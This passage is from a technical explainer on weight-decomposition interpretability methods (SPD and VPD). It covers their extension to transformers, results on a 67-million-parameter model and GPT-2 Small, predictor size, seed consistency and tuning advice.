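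Mayner also grouped the subcomponents of the VPD language model, whose correct grouping is unknown. In the main test, Mayner kept only some of the groups and measured how much the model's predictions changed, comparing the methods at equal total rank. Unrounded coactivation did better than K-FAC and another gradient-based measure on 784 combinations of text and random seed. In a further test, removing the groups chosen by coactivation also damaged bracket and pronoun predictions more, but it disrupted unrelated text more too, as one would expect if those groups were simply larger.

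None of these tests evaluated α, because the number of groups was fixed separately. A better grouping after training also cannot undo a split that the penalty caused during training. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that future methods could group subcomponents during training, so that each group shares a mask. The penalty could then count one identifier for the whole group, as APD's formula does, and a mechanism of rank 50 would no longer count as 50 mechanisms.

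## What happens when these losses are applied to transformers?

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens and passes information between them through attention, so whether it needs a subcomponent at one token can depend on the other tokens. SPD's original importance function could not account for this because each of its small networks received only one activation from one position. In November 2025, Christensen and Smith extended SPD to sequences and tested it on two transformers. They were outside the group that developed SPD but had contributed to its code and discussed the work with its developers.

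### Importances that depend on the surrounding text

Their example is the phrase "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". At "manager", the second "bank" probably matters more than the first. But an importance network that receives only the activation at each "bank" must give both the same importance if the activations are the same.

This is a particular problem in attention layers, which have four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much a token attends to each earlier token, the value matrix determines what information the earlier token supplies, and the output matrix writes the result back to the residual stream. Two tokens can supply identical values even when only one of them is attended to.

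Christensen and Smith placed a very small attention network, with one head and one layer, in front of the importance networks. It combines information from different positions, and the importance networks receive its output along with each token's own activations. On sequences of 1,024 tokens, this slowed training from 10 steps per second to 2, or to 6 with an optimised implementation.

### A two-layer transformer with a known circuit

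Their first target was a toy transformer with two attention layers, one head in each, and no other layers. It processes sequences of 64 tokens in which a marker token appears twice, once at a random place and once at the end. The model must predict the token that followed the first marker. Solving the task requires an induction head, which works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, the token after the first marker attends to the marker and so picks up the information that it follows one.
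2. In the second layer, the final marker attends to that token and copies its identity.

SPD started with 100 subcomponents per matrix. In five of the six query, key and value matrices, only one subcomponent was ever important, and it was important mostly at the positions where the circuit needs it. The second layer's value matrix used 11 subcomponents, about five at a time. Christensen and Smith think this is because the matrix has to transmit which of 128 tokens to copy, which takes more than one direction.

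The key subcomponent in the first layer seemed to match each token with the position after it. Removing the position information from the query reduced attention to the marker from 1.0 to 0.09, as this interpretation predicts.

The masked model's output almost exactly matched the target model's, but its attention patterns in the first layer did not. The divergence between the two models' patterns was 0.385 in that layer, compared with 0.002 in the second. This mismatch may be harmless, because training scored only the final prediction, and most of the first layer's attention has no effect on it.

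### Two sentences in GPT-2 Small

Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 Small on just two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. They wanted to find the weights that hold a single fact.

With so little data, SPD can reproduce the model's output without using its real mechanism. Most of the model's weights play no part in either sentence, so the optimiser can turn their subcomponents into a new mechanism, such as a few subcomponents in the last layer that write "golf" directly to the output. It can then mark the real mechanism as unneeded. Christensen and Smith often saw signs of this, with too many active subcomponents in the last layer and very few elsewhere.

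They responded with partial losses, which mask a random subset of the decomposed layers and keep the original weights in the rest. Machinery invented by the decomposition is missing whenever its layer keeps its original weights, and it may also be incompatible with the original weights of other layers. The partial losses had 100 times the coefficient of the losses that mask every layer. VPD's random selection of matrices works in a similar way. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the GPT-2 experiment as covering a single layer, but the partial losses mask a random subset of several layers, so the experiment must have covered more than one.

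The decomposition used 96 subcomponents in total. In the first layer's MLP, the block of neurons that follows attention, two subcomponents were active only on "obe" and "Bryant", and one only on "Woods". Suppressing their directions in the original model made the correct sport much less likely but had little effect on unrelated facts. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete.

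The suppression removes more than the subcomponents themselves. For unit vectors û and v̂ along the write and read directions, the edit is

W ← W − (ûᵀWv̂) · ûv̂ᵀ

The edit deletes everything the matrix passes from v̂ to û. Suppose the matrix passes 3 units and the subcomponent accounts for 1 of them. Ablating the subcomponent would leave 2 units, but the edit leaves none. The experiment therefore shows that SPD found directions that matter to the original model, but not that each subcomponent has the right size.

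Christensen and Smith call their evaluation qualitative and task-specific. They report no test with worst-case masks, no loss on ordinary text and no comparison of random seeds. For GPT-2 they used a simpler importance function without the attention network, so they tested their main change for sequences only on the toy model.

### A whole language model in 9,972 pieces

VPD was the first of these methods to decompose all the layers of a language model on ordinary text. Bushnaq and colleagues trained the target model, which has four layers and 67 million parameters, on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed only the 28 million parameters outside the embeddings, the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back.

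The table shows how many subcomponents each layer had at the start, how many were still "alive" at the end, and how many had an importance above 0 at an average token position. A subcomponent counts as alive if its average importance is above one millionth.

| Layer | At the start | Alive at the end | Active per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
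| 3 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

An average position therefore uses 2.1% of the live subcomponents, or between eight and nine per matrix. These 205 subcomponents contain between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, depending on which matrices they belong to, compared with 28 million decomposed weights.

An average of 205 subcomponents are active at each position, but a single prediction can depend on many more, because attention brings in information from earlier positions, each with its own active subcomponents. A 512-token text has about 105,000 combinations of a position and an active subcomponent. Most of these probably have no effect on any given prediction, but we can't tell how many do from the average per position.

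The live subcomponents also don't have to add up to the original weights. In layer 1's query matrix, only 15 of the 512 subcomponents stayed alive. Unless that matrix has a very low rank, most of its weights must be in dead subcomponents or in the remainder. According to VPD, the model rarely needs those weights on this kind of text.

### How much behaviour does the small set carry?

Bushnaq and colleagues used cross-entropy to measure how well the model predicts text under different masks, leaving out the remainder each time. Cross-entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token, so lower is better.

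| What stays in the model | Cross-entropy | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, whole | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with g above 0, whole | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with g above 0.1, whole | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each scaled by its own g | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with g above 0.5, whole | 3.02 | 8.0% |

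The last column shows how far into training the target model reached each masked model's cross-entropy. The target model reached a cross-entropy of 2.94 after 11.8% of its training, or about 11,800 of its 100,000 steps.

Raising the cross-entropy from 2.71 to 2.94 lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about a fifth, from 6.7% to 5.3%. Guessing uniformly among the tokens in the vocabulary would give a cross-entropy of 10.8, so the small set keeps 97% of the target model's improvement over guessing. But language models make most of that improvement early in training, by learning common words and phrases, so measured by training compute, the small set loses nearly nine tenths of the target model's progress.

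Compute recovered may be too harsh a measure, especially near the top of the scale. Training improves a model very slowly towards the end, so the 0.01 increase in cross-entropy in the second row corresponds to a loss of 17.6% of the compute. Models with equal cross-entropy can also behave differently. The masked model could be slightly worse at everything, or it could have lost a few abilities completely and kept the rest. Bushnaq and colleagues report that the text it generates is usually similar to the target model's, but this is a much looser test.

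Random masks give better results than keeping only the small set of subcomponents because they leave the supposedly unneeded ones at about half strength. Subcomponents with an importance of 0.1 or less contribute almost nothing to the network's behaviour, since removing them hardly changes the result.

For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite an earlier result in which replacing one layer of GPT-4 with a sparse dictionary of 16 million features recovered 10% of the compute. VPD masks a whole model and recovers a similar share, but the two models differ so much in size that the comparison is not very informative.

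Bushnaq and colleagues made a more useful comparison on the same model by replacing all four of its MLPs with transcoders, which are wide, sparse networks trained to imitate MLP layers. When each method used its usual training loss, VPD increased cross-entropy less than the transcoders did for the same number of active pieces. When the transcoders were also trained on the model's final output, the best of them increased it less than VPD did, by 0.23 compared with 0.42 in one setting.

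But those transcoders worked only under the conditions they were trained in. When transcoders trained on the original model's activations were given activations already altered by earlier transcoders, the increase rose to between 2.9 and 3.5. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every setting. This supports the idea that VPD keeps more of the target model's own computation, while the transcoders learn to compensate for one another's errors. VPD's increases here are larger than the 0.23 for masking all 24 matrices, which suggests that the two evaluations differ in some other way too.

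### Do the subcomponents mean anything?

A decomposition can predict text well even if its pieces are meaningless. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore gave a language model several pieces of text on which a subcomponent was important, plus one on which it was not, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing is right 20% of the time. VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as ordinary transcoders, and better than transcoders trained on the final output, but only when importances below 0.1 were ignored. Ignoring them is reasonable because they have little effect on cross-entropy.

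Some subcomponents also had the effects their descriptions suggest. The query and key subcomponents in layer 1 that are important at nearly every position seemed to direct attention to recent tokens. Ablating the query subcomponent greatly reduced this attention, while ablating other query subcomponents had very little effect. Its weights are spread across several attention heads, so studying one head at a time would reveal only part of this mechanism.

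In another experiment, Bushnaq and colleagues edited a single subcomponent so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked but also affected other predictions. They compared it with LoRA, a standard way of training a small change to a model's weights. LoRA gave better results overall with 947 training examples. With 10 examples, it did less damage than the edit to predictions near the emoticons, but more to predictions on other text. Bushnaq and colleagues call their example cherry-picked because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents used only for emoticons.

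### A predictor 19 times larger than the weights it explains

In VPD, one large transformer predicts all the importances. It receives the activations that enter all 24 weight matrices and returns 38,912 importances for every position. Its size follows from the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues give:

| Part of the predictor | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Input layer | 27,648 × 2,048 | 57 million |
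| Eight transformer layers | 8 × (4 × 2,048² + 2 × 2,048 × 8,192) | 403 million |
| Output layer | 2,048 × 38,912 | 80 million |
| Total | | about 539 million |

This is 19 times the number of weights that VPD decomposes and eight times the size of the target model. SPD's small networks, at 49 parameters per subcomponent, would have needed only 1.9 million.

The predictor is also bidirectional, so it receives later tokens as well as earlier ones, while the target model receives only earlier ones. The later tokens help because they can determine whether a subcomponent matters. For example, a value subcomponent at an opening bracket matters only if some later token attends to that bracket. The predictor therefore also receives the token that the target model is trained to predict. The reconstruction losses don't directly reward using that token, because they compare the masked model's output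 with the target model's probabilities, whatever token actually comes next.

Such a powerful predictor could still be doing work that the target model does not do. It can convey information through its choice of which subcomponents to keep, even though it cannot write to the output. A choice of 205 out of 9,972 subcomponents can carry up to about 1,400 bits, whereas identifying one token in the vocabulary takes fewer than 16.

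Suppose one subcomponent promotes "his", another promotes "her", and earlier subcomponents suppress whichever is wrong. The predictor could compute the right pronoun itself, mark only that pronoun's subcomponent as important, and mark the earlier subcomponents as unneeded. If the importances were used as masks, the output would be correct even though the explanation left out how the model suppresses the wrong pronoun.

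In an experiment on single prompts, the choice of subcomponents changed the model's answer. Bushnaq and colleagues had reduced the model to six subcomponents for a prompt that calls for "his". When they ran the "princess" prompt with the same six, the model predicted "his" instead of "her", which they take as a sign that it defaults to male pronouns. A separate optimisation had chosen the six, so the result is not evidence that the predictor changes answers in this way, but it shows that a predictor could.

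VPD's masks protect against this. In the pronoun example, the importances also allow a combination that keeps both pronoun subcomponents and removes the earlier computation. With that combination, nothing suppresses the wrong pronoun, so the reconstruction loss rises.

The same masks should stop VPD from replacing one mechanism with many overly specialised pieces, because many of the pieces marked as unneeded would stay switched on and spoil the output. This is also why Bushnaq and colleagues allowed complex predictors in SPD, where running the masked network tests the predictor's output.

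The argument is sound if the reconstruction holds for every permitted mask. But long adversarial attacks still break the decomposition, so some importances must be wrong, and the predictor could be performing some of the model's computation in those cases. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have investigated the predictor's depth less than some other settings, so it is hard to know how much the results depend on it. They consider the predictor's design relatively simple for the task and suspect that more sophisticated designs would predict importances more accurately.

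The description length behind these losses includes the subcomponents in use but not the rule that selects them. That makes sense for explaining a single prediction, which only takes a list of subcomponents. But finding out which subcomponents a new text needs requires running the predictor, and nobody has explained how the predictor works.

### Do different runs find the same subcomponents?

Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the main run with five random seeds. For each subcomponent in one run, they found the most similar subcomponent in another run, then averaged the cosine similarities. The last column gives the same measure for untrained subcomponents.

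| What they compared | After training | Before training |
|---|---|---|
| Write directions | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Read directions | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Whole rank-one matrices | 0.28 | 0.01 |

The similarities are far above chance but far below 1. The score for whole matrices is lower because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read and write directions. Grouping subcomponents into larger components raised this score only to 0.32.

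Transcoders trained to imitate individual layers were much more consistent, scoring 0.81 if they wrote to one layer and 0.61 if they wrote to several. Training them on the final output instead, as VPD does, lowered these scores to 0.44 and 0.35. Some of VPD's inconsistency may therefore come from matching only the output, which constrains the network's internal computations less.

An average of 0.28 could mean that every subcomponent has a weak match, or that about a quarter recur almost exactly while the rest hardly recur at all. The second case would be much more useful, because researchers could concentrate on the stable quarter.

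Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much these scores matter. They suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions instead of one correct set of mechanisms. If so, VPD's losses do not single out one decomposition, and a description of a particular subcomponent may apply only to the run that produced it.

The number of subcomponents in use was much more stable. Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents, from about 19,500 to 156,000. In every run, between 6,500 and 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens. This count uses a different definition of "alive" from the one that gives 9,972. The number active per position and the quality of the reconstruction also stayed about the same. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all the extra features they were given.

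This is good evidence that VPD does not keep dividing mechanisms simply because it has room to. Bushnaq and colleagues report the same pattern in every model they have decomposed with SPD or VPD.

They also checked for splitting directly, by measuring the share of pieces in a small decomposition that had more than one match in a larger one. The share was 57% for one kind of transcoder and 2.7% for VPD. The VPD figure is harder to interpret, because a match required a similarity above 0.5 between write directions. Even two VPD runs of the same size had an average best similarity of only 0.48, so many subcomponents may have had no match.

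### What still needs tuning

Bushnaq and colleagues list six settings that usually need adjusting for a new model. In their experience, the first three in the table need the most work.

| Setting | Value in the main run | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Importance-minimality coefficient | 0.0002 | Tune for each model |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 at the start | Tune for each model |
| Adversary's learning rate | 0.01 | Tune together with the main learning rate |
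| Frequency coefficient | 0.0001 | Start at half the minimality coefficient |
| Number of subcomponents | 38,912 | Up to about twice the number needed |
| Faithfulness coefficient | 10,000,000 | Increase tenfold until the unmasked error is negligible |

As in SPD, setting the minimality coefficient too high ruins the reconstruction, and setting it too low leaves too many subcomponents active.

The two learning rates interact because the adversary has to adapt to a constantly changing decomposition. Deeper models may need more adversarial updates per training step, with a lower adversarial learning rate to match. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues keep the number of updates times the learning rate at about 2, which lets a source move far enough in total to cross its whole range twice.

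The results are less sensitive to the other settings. The main run, for example, started with nearly four times as many subcomponents as it ended up using, well outside the recommended range. The suggested way to find the number needed is to start a trial run with too many and then plot the average importance of each, which usually drops sharply between live and dead subcomponents.

The total loss is a poor guide to the quality of the decomposition, because the faithfulness penalty accounted for about 24 of the 24.62 total at the end of the main run. Bushnaq and colleagues instead track the error under newly chosen adversarial masks and the number of active subcomponents per position.

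Each attempt at tuning takes a lot of compute. The main run processed about 13 billion tokens, compared with 52 billion for training the target model. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, and by that estimate training the predictor alone took about twice as much compute as training the target model. The masked passes through the target model add to this. Bushnaq and colleagues expect larger models to need a larger predictor.

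Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that future work could reduce the compute needed by decomposing a model only on text relevant to a particular question. But the GPT-2 experiment shows the risk of using too little data, because the decomposition can invent mechanisms in weights that the model does not need for the chosen text.

It is also uncertain how well VPD works on larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) claims that decompositions of larger models are uninterpretable and work poorly for editing. The paper proposes a competing method, and its case for that method is stronger if VPD has weaknesses, so the claim is a reason to test VPD on larger models but still needs independent replication. The detailed results for VPD come from the group that developed it and concern one main target model. The group also decomposed a two-layer model trained on simple stories, and its subcomponents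 were easier to understand, but its training text was much less varied.
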